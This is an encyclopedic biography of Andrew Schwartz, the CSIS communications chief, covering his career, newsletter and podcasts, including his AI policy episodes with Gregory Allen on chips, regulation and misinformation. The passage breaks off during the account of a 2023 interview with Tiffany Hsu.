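# Andrew Schwartz: CSIS communications chief and podcast host

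## Schwartz's career and his posts at CSIS

H. Andrew Schwartz (1 August 1968 – 16 July 2025) was an American journalist and communications executive. He worked for 20 years, until his death, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, D.C., where he was chief communications officer and also hosted podcasts. He was not a specialist in artificial intelligence (AI), but he appears in the record of the AI policy debate because he questioned the CSIS analyst Gregory C. Allen about AI laws, chips and security on The AI Policy Podcast. CSIS lists ten podcast episodes under his name for the last weeks of his life, from 23 June to 10 July 2025. Two are about AI, five are about Iran, and the others cover NATO, trade and keeping beaches clean.

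A think tank studies public policy and tries to reach policymakers through reports, briefings, public events and the press. CSIS dates from 1962, works mainly on foreign policy and security, and in 2007 described itself as a bipartisan non-profit offering "practical policy solutions to decision makers". It takes no institutional position on specific policies, and CSIS Press said in its *Publications Catalog* (2008) that the views in its publications were the authors' alone. As CSIS's spokesman, Schwartz therefore had the job of bringing other people's analysis to reporters, officials and the public, with no institutional position on Iran or AI to defend.

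Most accounts of Schwartz's career come from CSIS, his old university or his friends, and are favorable. A 2005 newspaper report and a 2016 article from a foundation provide a partial check on them.

### Before CSIS

Schwartz took a BA in political science at Tulane University in New Orleans in 1990. He had expected to go on to law school, but communications had begun to interest him more, Lough reported in *Alumni Spotlight* (2020), a profile for Tulane's alumni. Schwartz told Lough that he joined Tulane Students Against Apartheid in his third year and reckoned that other students would care about the cause if somebody they looked up to asked them to. He lived two blocks from the Neville Brothers, the New Orleans band, so he asked Cyril Neville for help. Schwartz said Neville mentioned the group at every show he played for the rest of Schwartz's time at Tulane, and afterwards too. This is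 his own account, given thirty years later, but it recognisably matches how he later worked, by finding a person the audience already trusted to carry the message.

CSIS and Lough give slightly different accounts of Schwartz's first jobs in politics. According to CSIS, he was a legislative fellow for two Louisiana Democrats, Senator J. Bennett Johnston and Representative Lindy Boggs, and a research assistant to Stuart Eizenstat, formerly President Carter's domestic policy adviser, at the law firm Powell, Goldstein, Frazer and Murphy. According to Lough, he interned for Boggs and for Representative Mickey Leland of Texas while he was still a student, then did more work on Capitol Hill after he graduated. The accounts could both be right. He then went to American University in Washington, where he completed an MA in broadcast journalism and public policy in 1995.

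Schwartz's first job in journalism was at Fox News Channel, where he was one of the first employees. The channel went on air in October 1996. He became a producer for *Special Report with Brit Hume*, its evening programme of political news, and then a White House producer. Schwartz told Lough that Fox was then a start-up, meant as "a cool alternative to CNN", and that it did straight news during his seven years there and only later became a political channel. He also wrote for newspapers, including the Washington Post, and for OffBeat, a New Orleans music magazine.

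After Fox he became a spokesman for the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), the main pro-Israel lobby in the United States. CSIS listed this post in an older biography, *H. Andrew Schwartz*, but left it out of the last one, and Lough's profile goes straight from Fox to CSIS. He certainly held the job, because Jewish Journal's *AIPAC Packs Punch Despite Fed Probe* quoted him in that role on 28 April 2005. His starting date is less clear. If he went directly from Fox, he would have started around 2003 or 2004, seven years after Fox News launched.

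Schwartz was speaking for AIPAC while federal investigators were looking into whether the lobby and two of its senior employees had passed classified information to the Israeli government. The two men denied any wrongdoing, and AIPAC had just cut ties with them. Another spokesman, Patrick Dorton, handled questions about the dismissals, while Schwartz insisted on the organisation's independence. He told the paper that AIPAC was "not a foreign agent" and represented more than 100,000 Americans. He also argued on AIPAC's behalf that the United States and the Europeans should work to make Iran give up its pursuit of nuclear weapons. A few months later he moved to CSIS, where his job no longer involved advocating a fixed position.

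### Titles and duties at CSIS

Schwartz joined CSIS in August 2005 as deputy director for external relations, which covered nearly all of the think tank's outward-facing work. By November 2008 CSIS was directing media inquiries to him as vice president of external relations. He was senior vice president by October 2016 and chief communications officer by August 2017, a title he kept until he died.

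*Andrew Schwartz Must Be Remembered*, written by Neal Urwitz for National Security Journal, gives the best picture of the early years. Urwitz went to work for Schwartz at 22, matching reporters with CSIS experts who could give them background and quotes. In early 2008 a journalist he had helped lost her job and found another at an outlet he thought "kooky". He asked Schwartz whether CSIS should keep giving her interviews, since the association might hurt its reputation. Schwartz answered, "we're helping her. Big time." She later became a broadcast host. Urwitz presents this as an act of kindness, which it probably was, but such help is also how a press office keeps its contacts.

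Urwitz also recalled that Schwartz told journalists who used to call him for help to call his young assistant instead, and that he created a post for a colleague who wanted to be a graphic designer. When the head of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, asked him to suggest a communications director, he recommended Urwitz, although the two institutions competed for press coverage and donors. These are a grieving friend's memories and not an assessment of the department, but in all of them Schwartz is good with people. Urwitz described him as a Democrat who had worked for Fox News and whose many Republican colleagues at CSIS relied on his advice.

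Schwartz's duties grew with his titles. According to the older biography, from his time as senior vice president, he was in charge of CSIS's relations with the press and Congress, large events, publications, the website and marketing. The last biography adds streaming and broadcasting, social media, and the Dracopoulos iDeas Lab, CSIS's multimedia production unit. Not all of these additions came with the new title, since he was already speaking for the lab as senior vice president in 2016.

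By December 2020 he had a team of 45, according to Lough. Outside CSIS, he helped the journalist Kristen Welker prepare to moderate a presidential debate that year, did some media consulting, and was writing a book about the Grateful Dead and the band's third generation of fans. He had already published *Overload*, a book on the news business, with the broadcaster and CSIS trustee Bob Schieffer. At various times he taught as an adjunct at the University of Southern California's journalism school and sat on the board of the National Press Foundation.

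Schwartz plausibly helped CSIS, which Washington insiders already knew, reach a wider audience. Lough, writing for an alumni office, goes further and credits him with "building a think tank from obscurity to ubiquity", but CSIS was hardly obscure in Washington when he arrived. It was over forty years old, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, had chaired its board since 1999.

### The iDeas Lab and "digital first"

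The main tool for this was the iDeas Lab, which opened in 2011 with money from Andreas Dracopoulos, a CSIS trustee. According to CSIS's *Dracopoulos iDeas Lab*, the lab employs web developers, designers, animators, and video and audio producers, who work with the think tank's experts to turn research into videos, podcasts, interactive websites and charts.

An outside writer who visited for Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Think Tank Digital* (2016) found an open-plan basement with white desks and large monitors that looked more like a web start-up than a policy institute. Schwartz showed off the space with some pride, but acknowledged that he was asking experts who had trained all their lives to write research papers and memos to communicate in another way. "Not everyone was convinced right away," he said.

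The article's main example of what the lab could do is the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, which CSIS launched in November 2014. China was building on disputed reefs in the South China Sea, and the public had seen little of the evidence, though not all of it was secret. CSIS worked with the satellite imagery company Digital Globe and built an interactive feature from pictures of Fiery Cross Reef, where China seemed to be building a military base. The New York Times put the story and the images on its front page, and Congress then held hearings. The Chinese embassy complained of a lack of balance. Bonnie Glaser, a CSIS adviser on Asia, replied that the project had also looked at land reclamation by Vietnam and others.

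Michael Green, who headed the Asia work at CSIS, led the project with Paul Franz, the lab's director of technology. Schwartz contributed by overseeing the unit that made it possible and arguing for that unit within CSIS, though this doesn't make the idea his. The foundation was not an entirely neutral observer, because it had paid for another website that Glaser ran with the lab's help, a guide to Chinese power with a 3D model of China's aircraft carrier.

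John Hamre, president of CSIS throughout Schwartz's time there, went further in his statement of 17 July 2025, CSIS's *In Memoriam* (2025). He credited Schwartz with seeing the power of social media "well before others" and with championing the iDeas Lab, which he said gave CSIS a "digital first" way of working. Hamre did not define the phrase, but in publishing it usually means planning the online version of a piece of work from the start, rather than after the printed report is finished. CSIS reused the text to announce its memorial event that September, *Honoring the Life of Andrew Schwartz*, so the two pages are a single source.

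The part about the lab is well supported, since the 2016 article shows Schwartz making the case for it nine years earlier. "Well before others" is more doubtful, at least if it covers more than social media. Carnegie Corporation of New York treats the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations as the early movers online, in the decade before the lab became well known. The Council overhauled its site after 2005, saw its traffic triple within about a year, and later won Emmy awards for web documentaries. The article's author had helped to run that overhaul and may have remembered it favorably. The claim about social media rests only on the word of Hamre, who gave no dates or examples.

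Urwitz called Schwartz a digital-first pioneer "who could barely turn on his computer". If that is even roughly true, he contributed to the change through persuasion, hiring and a producer's sense of what an audience will sit through, and left the technical work to others.

### The Evening

Schwartz wrote regularly in his own voice in *The Evening*, an email newsletter on international affairs that went to subscribers from Monday to Thursday. The edition of 4 May 2015 was fairly typical. Schwartz began with other people's reporting of the day's news, in this case that the Gulf states wanted American weapons and security guarantees in return for backing a nuclear deal with Iran. Under the label "Dive Deeper" he then pointed to a CSIS presentation on missile defence in the Gulf. He repeated this pattern down the page, following a story that readers had probably seen already with a CSIS expert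 who could explain it.

The newsletter promoted CSIS, but Schwartz also included work from other institutions. In the same edition, he recommended a Council on Foreign Relations map of violence in Nigeria and an event on how to manage a think tank, held at the Wilson Center, another Washington institute. The edition also had a number of the day, a short question and answer with an expert, and notices of the next day's events. Schwartz had been thinking about the New Orleans jazz festival, which had closed that weekend, and he ended with a link to a rare film of the pianist Professor Longhair.

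He kept up the musical endings for a decade, and in a 2025 edition he sent readers to a Grateful Dead medley by the band Goose. According to his CSIS biography, he wrote the newsletter nightly. In the note at the foot of the 2025 edition, he still called it "my daily guide", but in the next sentence he credited two colleagues, Lauren Adler and Ava Rose, and the external relations team with composing it. He had help by the end, at least, so a given line in a late edition may not be his.

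## The Truth of the Matter and his other general podcasts

Schwartz's own words are easier to identify on his podcasts than in The Evening, a newsletter that a team helped write. Apart from The AI Policy Podcast, he worked on four podcasts at CSIS, covering the news business, trade, Korea and the week's headlines. On all four, he paired the news with somebody who could explain it, much as he did in The Evening, but he asked the questions himself.

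### About the News and *Overload*

About the News, the earliest of the four, began in 2016. Schwartz hosted it with Schieffer, who had spent forty years at CBS News and hosted its interview programme Face the Nation. CSIS made it with the Bob Schieffer College of Communication at Texas Christian University, where Schwartz served on the board of visitors. The college's announcement, *Bob Schieffer's new podcast series*, described a podcast with the same hosts and partners called State of Journalism, which was probably the original name of About the News. The first guests were the hosts of the television show Morning Joe, Martin Baron of the Washington Post, David Rhodes of CBS News and Ben Smith of BuzzFeed.

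Schieffer was the star of the podcast, as its full title, *Bob Schieffer's "About the News" with H. Andrew Schwartz*, makes clear. The idea was to have journalists talk about how they report the news. The media critic Dan Kennedy came on to discuss his research on Jeff Bezos's ownership of the Washington Post, as he recounted in *Talking with Bob Schieffer about the future of news*. By the summer of 2017 the guests were mostly reporters and commentators on the Trump White House, though the political scientist Graham Allison came on to talk about China. In the last episode that CSIS lists, from 26 September 2017, Evan Osnos of the New Yorker discusses his reporting from Pyongyang.

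Schieffer and Schwartz's book, *Overload: Finding the Truth in Today's Deluge of News* (2017), has the same billing. It reuses parts of the podcast, as Kennedy noted in his review for the Boston public broadcaster WGBH (2017). *Overload* argues that people now get more news than they can use, with fewer editors to sort it. The technology journalist Walt Mossberg, one of the interviewees, described "way more journalists, way more information providers, and way less curation." Schieffer also quotes the late New York Times reporter Jim Naughton, who was not surprised that people reached different conclusions once they got their facts from different outlets. Kennedy connected that split with the rise of Fox News and talk radio, which is a little awkward for the book because Schwartz was one of Fox News's first employees.

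Schieffer argues that since the attacks of 11 September 2001, reporters have had a duty to knock down false stories quickly as well as to get things right. The economics make this harder. One writer of fake news reported making $10,000 to $30,000 a month, while newspapers were closing and some states no longer had a single paper covering their members of Congress. "We can't knock down every lie as it comes out," Schieffer said at Harvard that October, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Bob Schieffer* (2017). In an interview with Publishers Weekly (2017), he put more emphasis on selection, borrowing a line from Evan Smith of the Texas Tribune that a journalist's job is to say "Stop! This is important." Schwartz was already doing much the same in his newsletter.

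Jennifer Bort Yacovissi, reviewing *Overload* for the Washington Independent Review of Books, wanted journalism courses to make it required reading, but criticised it for never explaining how news organisations can earn enough online, where readers expect to pay nothing. Kennedy called it a "quick and useful survey" but warned readers that he could not be unbiased, because he had been on the podcast and Schieffer had quoted him in the book and endorsed Kennedy's next one. He also doubted Schieffer's closing claim that a reporter's role is "simply to ask questions" until somebody answers, writing that it was no longer that simple and that Schieffer knew it.

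CSIS's biography of Schwartz dates *Overload* to 2016, which must be a mistake. Foreword Reviews gives the publication date as 1 October 2017, and the book could hardly have come out in 2016 because it includes a post-mortem on that November's election. The biography also says that Schwartz coauthored it. The title page loosely supports this, but Karl Helicher's review for Foreword Reviews credited him with three chapters, on how technology was changing the media industries. The opinions about politics and the press in the rest of the book are better read as Schieffer's.

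### The Truth of the Matter

Two years later, Schwartz and Schieffer started another podcast together, this time about policy rather than journalism. CSIS (2019) launched The Truth of the Matter on 12 September 2019 and promised a weekly programme in which the hosts would "turn to nonpartisan experts". Schieffer said the public had a growing number of questions about world affairs and few places to find "thoughtful, nonpartisan discussion", and that he and Schwartz would talk to "CSIS experts and others".

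Eight of the first ten episodes in the feed of CSIS's *The Truth of the Matter* feature only Schieffer and the think tank's own experts. The first guest was Hamre, CSIS's president. Of the other two episodes, one features Bradley Moss, a lawyer who explained the law protecting whistleblowers in the intelligence agencies, and one is a nine-minute recording from the green room before a CSIS event on Iran, in which David Sanger of the New York Times took part. The hosts followed the news closely. When President Trump ordered American troops out of northern Syria in October 2019, they covered the order in three episodes in a row, each with a different CSIS scholar.

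Schieffer seems to have left the podcast early in 2020, after which Schwartz was the regular host. The latest episode credited to Schieffer on CSIS's *Bob Schieffer* page is about Libya and dated 10 February 2020, although he appeared at CSIS events until at least December 2021. On the page for *The Truth of the Matter*, CSIS summed up the podcast's approach as "No Spin, No Bombast, No finger pointing. Just informed discussion."

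Episodes usually ran 10 to 35 minutes, with one guest discussing one question from the news. In 2023 Schwartz recorded several episodes in this format with Gregory Allen on AI. After a major event, he recorded an "emergency" episode the same day or soon after.

June 2025 was the busiest test of this. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and leadership on 13 June, and that afternoon CSIS released an emergency episode with its scholars Seth Jones, Emily Harding and Ben Jensen. It released eight more episodes on Iran by 27 June. On 17 June Tom Karako, who directs CSIS's work on missile defence, explained that Israel could not completely destroy Iran's hardened nuclear sites. Eliot Cohen discussed Israel's aims the next day, and on 20 June Norman Roule, a former intelligence officer, considered how the war might end. On 23 June Iran struck Al Udeid, the largest American base in the Middle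 East, and CSIS released an episode about the strike with Mona Yacoubian before six that evening, Washington time.

After the ceasefire, Schwartz turned from the events of the war to what it had achieved. Jon Alterman considered whether the war would discourage other countries from seeking nuclear weapons or encourage them. Karako returned on 25 June to assess conflicting reports of the damage. Dennis Ross of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, who had served in five administrations, discussed whether Iran had misread Israel. Finally, Heather Williams, a nuclear specialist at CSIS, cautioned against the widely used word "obliteration", saying, "I think there's a little more nuance to it."

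Together, the nine episodes were a decent short course on the war. But Ross was the only guest from outside CSIS, and no Iranian or Israeli official appeared to answer for their government's conduct.

Schwartz also covered other subjects in the same weeks. He recorded 15 episodes of the nominally weekly show between 3 June and 10 July. Thomas Christensen, a China scholar, asked what the end point of American competition with China should be. Max Bergmann of CSIS discussed the NATO summit at which the allies agreed to aim for spending 5 percent of GDP on defence, and said the Europeans had made promises they did not intend to keep, at least in the near term. Mara Dias of the Surfrider Foundation talked about polluted water at American beaches. CSIS connected this to security in the episode description, noting that Navy SEALs and Border Patrol officers have to go into that water too.

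Two of the 15 episodes were about AI, and both had guests from outside CSIS. Gopi Kallayil, Google's chief business strategist for AI, told Schwartz and another CSIS host, Mariana Campero, that AI was "the most profound technology ever created by human beings." His episode ran 47 minutes, by far the longest of the 15. The other guests, Kemba Walden and Devin Lynch of the Paladin Global Institute, had worked in the White House office for cyber policy, which Walden had led for a time. They discussed their new report on securing the layers of infrastructure that AI depends on, which one of them called "a whole tangled mess."

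That conversation came out on 10 July 2025, six days before Schwartz died. CSIS had released no further episodes in the series by June 2026.

### The Trade Guys and The Impossible State

Both of Schwartz's specialist podcasts began in 2018 and continued after his death. The Trade Guys were Scott Miller, who had run global trade policy at Procter & Gamble, and William Reinsch, who had headed the National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, and then held CSIS's chair in international business. Schwartz joined them and opened the show by saying it covered trade "in terms that everyone can understand", as he did in *Trade Guys on the Road*, which the three recorded before a live audience at George Washington University.

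An early episode, *Goodbye to Harley Davidson and the WTO?*, illustrates his method. Harley-Davidson had announced that it would move some production abroad to escape European tariffs. Schwartz explained this in a sentence, played a clip of President Trump telling the company not to "get cute with us", and asked whether the president's America First strategy was good for America. Listeners could follow this without knowing any tariff law, and the question was open enough for the two experts to answer however they liked.

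They discussed the replacement of NAFTA by the USMCA, the tariff war with China, and the shortages of the pandemic. Guests listed in CSIS's *Podcast Episodes* and on the show's feed include the ambassadors of Sweden and New Zealand, but also many people with something to gain from trade policy, such as representatives of oil companies, corn growers and clothing firms. In 2020 Schwartz and the two experts were already discussing a possible ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China's biggest chipmaker. Export controls of this kind later became a regular topic of his AI episodes.

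Jack Caporal, a CSIS trade researcher, filled in when Schwartz was away, including for the hundredth episode. CSIS still listed Schwartz on an episode from 30 June 2025. Miller and Reinsch have since continued on their own and were still releasing episodes in June 2026, according to the feed of CSIS's *The Trade Guys*.

The Impossible State, a podcast about North Korea, began on 25 May 2018, just after Trump called off his planned summit with Kim Jong Un. In the first episode, Victor Cha explained what might happen next. Cha holds CSIS's Korea chair and had been deputy head of the American delegation at the six-nation talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. The summit took place after all, and within weeks the podcast had covered its outcome, human rights in North Korea (with Joseph Kim, who had defected in 2006), and how inspectors might verify disarmament. Schwartz hosted the first two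 live episodes in March and April 2019, and Cha's students attended the second.

His role seems to have shrunk later. In 2023, CSIS still named him as host on its page for *The Impossible State* but credited several of that year's episodes only to Cha and other scholars. Cha is now the host.

### Interviewing his own colleagues

Schwartz ran CSIS's media relations and marketing while he hosted these programmes, so it was his job to promote the work of most of his guests. *Overload* lists "maintaining independence from sources and subjects, disclosing conflicts of interest" among the principles of journalism, and he fell short of the first nearly every week. In the opening episode of *The Truth of the Matter*, he and Schieffer, a CSIS trustee, interviewed Schwartz's boss.

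Schwartz's job as a promoter of CSIS shows in these episodes. In the second, Seth Jones discussed an attack on Saudi Arabia's oil facilities, and CSIS's description of the episode calls his report on Iranian threats to such sites "prescient and relevant". In another, *Bad Ideas in National Security Podcast*, Schwartz and three CSIS scholars discussed a CSIS series of articles, including their own. After Schwartz's death, Hamre praised him because he "skillfully lifted up the work of senior scholars", which is higher praise for a communications chief than for an interviewer. Schwartz had less freedom to annoy his guests than a newspaper reporter, who can usually find another source, because he would have had to keep promoting their work.

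But Schwartz had no institutional line to protect, so he could let his guests be blunt, as Bergmann was about NATO. He knew which experts at CSIS could explain a missile strike and could interview them within hours. Without him, much of what they knew would have gone into papers for officials and other specialists. Outlets without a think tank behind them also face pressures. Mossberg says in *Overload* that many old newspapers would have killed a story about a crooked car dealer if the dealer was their biggest advertiser.

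The arrangement probably did little harm when a guest was explaining events, such as what Iran had hit and with which weapons. It mattered more when a scholar discussed his own report or forecast, because neither the lone guest nor the friendly host had much reason to look for weak points. CSIS had promised listeners that its experts would be nonpartisan, and on the whole it seems to have kept that promise, though a nonpartisan programme can still favour the institution that makes it.

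CSIS disclosed more in some places than in others. It gave Schwartz's job title in the 2019 launch announcement and on the Trade Guys website, where CSIS's *The Show* also mentions that Reinsch advised a law firm. In the general description of The Truth of the Matter sent to podcast apps, CSIS called him only "host Andrew Schwartz". Someone who found the show there could see that CSIS produced it, but not that the host ran CSIS's press office.

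## How he came to cover AI policy

Schwartz came to AI through one of the colleagues he interviewed, Gregory C. Allen, and their first topic was computer chips, which Schwartz already knew about from The Trade Guys. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration announced export controls that limited China's access to American AI and semiconductor technology. A month later Allen explained them on The Truth of the Matter, in an episode called *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI*. CSIS called the controls "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations" in the episode notes. OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after the episode, so Schwartz was covering AI slightly before most of the public had a reason to care about it.

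### Gregory Allen on The Truth of the Matter

Allen directed the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, CSIS's AI policy programme, later renamed the Wadhwani AI Center. He also directed the CSIS AI Council. Its co-chairs in 2023 were Accenture chief executive Julie Sweet and Microsoft president Brad Smith, according to the notes for The Truth of the Matter's *AI and the G7* (2023).

Between 12 May and 13 September 2023, Allen was the guest on five of the podcast's 24 episodes, more than anybody else. In the first, he discussed his new report on China's strategy in what he called the "microchip tech war". On 19 May, he returned for ten minutes to discuss how the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, should try to regulate AI, which they were about to discuss at their summit, and why this was new to them. Allen's council had published its own recommendations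 for the summit in April, and CSIS linked to them in the episode notes, much as Schwartz would have done in The Evening.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In the next episode of The Truth of the Matter, *AI Warnings Changed Everything* (12 June), Allen discussed how the debate had changed since then. Extinction never became a regular topic on Schwartz's programme, though, and Allen's next two episodes were about Congress and drones.

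On 21 June, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, gave a speech at CSIS to launch his framework for dealing with AI. The Evening led with the speech that night, and two days later Allen returned to The Truth of the Matter to discuss it for 18 minutes. Schwartz's department, which also ran large events, was involved in all three, though he may have had nothing to do with getting Schumer to come.

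In September Allen discussed Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of drones within two years to offset China's industrial advantages. Schwartz relied heavily on Allen for his AI coverage in 2023, though he went outside CSIS once that summer to interview the New York Times reporter Tiffany Hsu about AI and misinformation.

### The start of The AI Policy Podcast

Four months after the Replicator episode, CSIS launched *The AI Policy Podcast* with Allen and Schwartz. A one-minute trailer on 17 January 2024 advertised "a deep dive into the world of AI policy" every two weeks. CSIS released the first two episodes, a review of AI in 2023 and a look ahead to 2024, on 23 January.

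Three days later, CSIS released the first of them again as The Truth of the Matter's *AI 2023 Year in Review* (2024). CSIS calls a recording that it releases on two podcasts a crossover episode. Schwartz had already made one in August 2023 with The CommonHealth, CSIS's health policy podcast, and he and Allen made another in January 2025 about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Crossovers were an easy way to tell the general podcast's listeners about a specialist one. The Truth of the Matter presents Schwartz as the interviewer, who "sits down with" Allen, while the trailer for the new podcast names Allen first and Schwartz as his cohost.

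CSIS did not explain in its notes for the trailer, the first episode or the later memorial episode why Schwartz took up AI or who proposed the podcast, so any account of this is a guess. He had hosted podcasts built around CSIS's trade and Korea experts since 2018, and by the autumn of 2023 Allen was his most frequent recent guest, so a podcast on AI was an obvious next step. But the idea could just as easily have come from Allen, whose centre produced the programme and whom CSIS later called its "founding host". Each of Schwartz's episodes with Allen in 2022 and 2023 followed a news event or a CSIS report, so he seems to have covered AI more because it was timely than out of personal enthusiasm.

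### How the two divided the work

Schwartz asked the questions and Allen answered as the expert, much as they had on The Truth of the Matter. A typical episode had no guest and covered two to five news stories, and CSIS listed the minute each began. Somewhat more than half of the episodes followed this format. The others were interviews, which could last well over an hour, or recordings of CSIS events.

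The podcast soon became more frequent than its original fortnightly schedule. CSIS released 57 episodes between 23 January 2024 and 16 July 2025, or about one every nine or ten days, and by the spring of 2025 the podcast was close to weekly. On 13 January 2025, CSIS released an "emergency podcast" about the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, a rule published that day that sorted countries into three groups for buying advanced AI chips. The next day Schwartz and Allen recorded another with Joseph Majkut, who runs CSIS's energy programme, about an executive order on power and data centres for AI. The podcast added video in February.

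Several episodes were Allen's alone, or at least CSIS named no other host. He interviewed:

- Radha Plumb, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer (July 2024)
- the chief technology officers of Central Command and the Navy, together with their counterpart on the Army chief of staff's team (October 2024)
- Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI (December 2024)
- Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, on AI regulation by states and cities (March 2025)
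- Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance (April 2025)

CSIS also named only Allen in its notes for a special episode on the Paris AI summit in February 2025. On 16 December 2024, Ana Swanson of the New York Times hosted instead of Schwartz or Allen, and asked people from the Abundance Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the R Street Institute what to expect from the second Trump administration.

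For most of the other episodes, the notes use only "we", which does not always mean Allen and Schwartz. For example, CSIS credits the 26 March 2025 episode, *AI Action Plan RFI, California's AI Policy Working Group Report*, to Allen and Brielle Hill, who was a chief of staff at CSIS. The notes name Schwartz for the energy episode with Majkut and for a 7 May 2025 episode about the federal budget, chips and the Chinese leadership's study session on AI. He was certainly a regular, but he may not have appeared in all 57 episodes.

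### What the podcast covered

The podcast often covered export controls, partly because the government kept changing them. On 10 April 2025 it covered reports that Nvidia's H20 chip would be exempt, and less than two weeks later it covered the Trump administration's decision to control the chip after all. On 7 May the hosts discussed what might happen to the Diffusion Framework before companies had to comply on 15 May, and a week later they discussed the administration's decision to rescind it. A podcast suited both subjects because a written report could easily have been out of date before it was published.

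Five episodes between January and July 2025 discussed DeepSeek. The two in January covered its new models and the reaction to them. Later ones covered Xi Jinping's meeting with the heads of Chinese AI companies, a report by Allen's centre on what DeepSeek meant for export controls, and the company's military ties. Other episodes on chips discussed smuggling, China's own controls on gallium and germanium, and the state of the industry with Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*.

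The podcast followed the European Union's AI Act from early 2024 until it came into force that August, and then interviewed Dragoș Tudorache, who had helped steer it through the European Parliament. In the United States, it covered the AI roadmap that Schumer and a bipartisan group of senators published in May 2024, and SB 1047, a contested California bill. In the summer of 2025 the main question was whether states should be able to regulate AI at all. House Republicans wanted a moratorium on state and local AI laws, which the podcast discussed on 4 June. On 2 July it reported that the Senate had voted to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

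Military AI came up nearly as often. The hosts discussed autonomous weapons in Ukraine, the Israeli military's reported use of AI, and an Air Force programme to build autonomous combat aircraft. Allen's centre had also written a report on the Air Force programme. In May 2024 they returned to Replicator, which Schwartz and Allen had first discussed eight months earlier.

The podcast discussed AI safety mostly by covering institutions. The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute to advance the science of AI safety. The podcast covered the institute's new consortium in March 2024, its staffing in May, and a talk at CSIS by its director, Elizabeth Kelly, in August. By June 2025 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the podcast covered that too. Britain had already renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

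The programme gave less time to the safety of particular AI models. The episode of 4 June 2025 had "Safety Concerns About Anthropic's Newest Model" in its title, but it devoted less than seven of its 33 minutes to that model, Claude Opus 4, compared with 18 to the moratorium and eight to federal spending on AI. That split is reasonable for a programme about government policy, though a listener who relied on it would have learned much more about restrictions on buying chips than about the risks of AI models.

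CSIS later corrected that episode because someone on it had presented The Hill's paraphrase of Representative Laurel Lee as a direct quote. It had also corrected a figure for AI investment in November 2024. Published corrections are less common on podcasts than at newspapers, and they are to the programme's credit.

CSIS was less forthcoming about its ties to industry. In its notes on the G7 in 2023, it had named Microsoft's president as a co-chair of Allen's AI Council. But when the podcast discussed Microsoft's investment in the Emirati AI company G42 in April 2024, the notes did not mention the council. The hosts may well have brought it up on air, and Microsoft's role at CSIS was publicly known. But this conflict differed from Schwartz's own, because CSIS was analysing a company whose president had helped to lead one of its councils.

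### The podcast after Schwartz

On 29 July 2025, 13 days after Schwartz died, CSIS released a memorial episode of about nine minutes, *In Memoriam: Andrew Schwartz, Our Friend and Colleague*. In the episode notes, CSIS called him the podcast's "beloved co-host", whose "humor, personal stories, and passion shaped this show", and a "tireless champion" of the Wadhwani AI Center's work. Promoting that work was also part of his job as communications chief.

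After Schwartz's death, Allen continued as the only named host, and the news episodes became longer, at least at first. Eleven of them from late February to early July 2025 averaged 34 minutes, and the first five after his death averaged 51. Schwartz may have kept Allen brief, having once been a television producer. But five episodes is a small sample, and the longest of them covered a big political fight over selling the H20 chip to China.

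Allen presented the news on his own only for a time. In the spring of 2026, four of the ten most recent episodes on his page for *The AI Policy Podcast* had no outside guest or new host to introduce, and he shared the credit for each of the four with a colleague, Sadie McCullough or Matt Mande. They had probably taken over a role similar to Schwartz's. By then Allen was a senior adviser at the centre, and Aalok Mehta was its director.

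On 16 April 2026, in *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, Allen announced that he was leaving CSIS and introduced Mehta as the new host. Mehta presented his first episode on 28 May, beginning with Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. A year earlier, the podcast had discussed what AI policy might look like under the new pope. Mehta's episode also covered an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump had postponed. Two weeks later, after Trump had issued the order, the podcast covered it again.

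## What he asked and said about AI in three episodes

Schwartz's approach to AI is clearest in three episodes that CSIS transcribed, one from July 2023 and two from consecutive days in January 2025. The transcripts contain errors. In one, the AI researcher François Chollet appears as "Francoise Sole", and the end of one man's sentence is sometimes attributed to the other. Most of Schwartz's questions are long enough to attribute to him safely, but some of the shorter remarks under his name may not be his.

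### Misinformation, with Tiffany Hsu

On 18 July 2023 Schwartz interviewed Hsu, of the New York Times, in a conversation CSIS published as *Distrust of Everything* (2023). He began with a broad question about how AI was changing the spread of misinformation. Hsu said it was changing the scale and realism. Foreign propaganda campaigns used to give themselves away with mistakes in English, and people could only type so many false stories, but chatbots removed both limits.

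Schwartz knew some of Hsu's work and used it to prompt her. He suggested that the services for detecting AI fakes "don't get it right all the time", and she described testing them with a colleague on an AI picture of a Neanderthal about 20 feet tall beside two people of normal size. None of the detectors caught it on the first pass, though any human could see it was fake. He then asked what this would do to public trust in elections and national security. Hsu said experts were "petrified". The Republican National Committee had already run an attack ad made with AI and disclosed this only in tiny type. She also explained the "liar's dividend": once voters know that photos can be faked, a politician caught in a real one can say that AI made it.

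His best question was how "even the most discerning people" would notice labels that are so small, especially on a phone. Hsu agreed and mentioned research suggesting that people who are scrolling quickly often ignore labels. She said some people therefore wanted to watermark images or attach a record of their origin from the start, but that this had issues too. Schwartz didn't ask what the issues were. He asked whether voice helped, and learned that cloned voices were among the hardest fakes to detect.

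He was less well prepared on the courts. He asked Hsu about "one of your recent articles", on a judge's order in a case involving Louisiana and Missouri. She replied that a colleague had written it and that she wasn't sure how much it had to do with AI. She still found a connection, saying the order could stop officials from warning social media companies about something like the fake photo of an explosion at the Pentagon, which had briefly moved markets. Schwartz then asked whether misinformation researchers were worried about the order and, predictably, they were. He never asked why the judge had ruled that way, so listeners heard very little of the free speech argument for the order.

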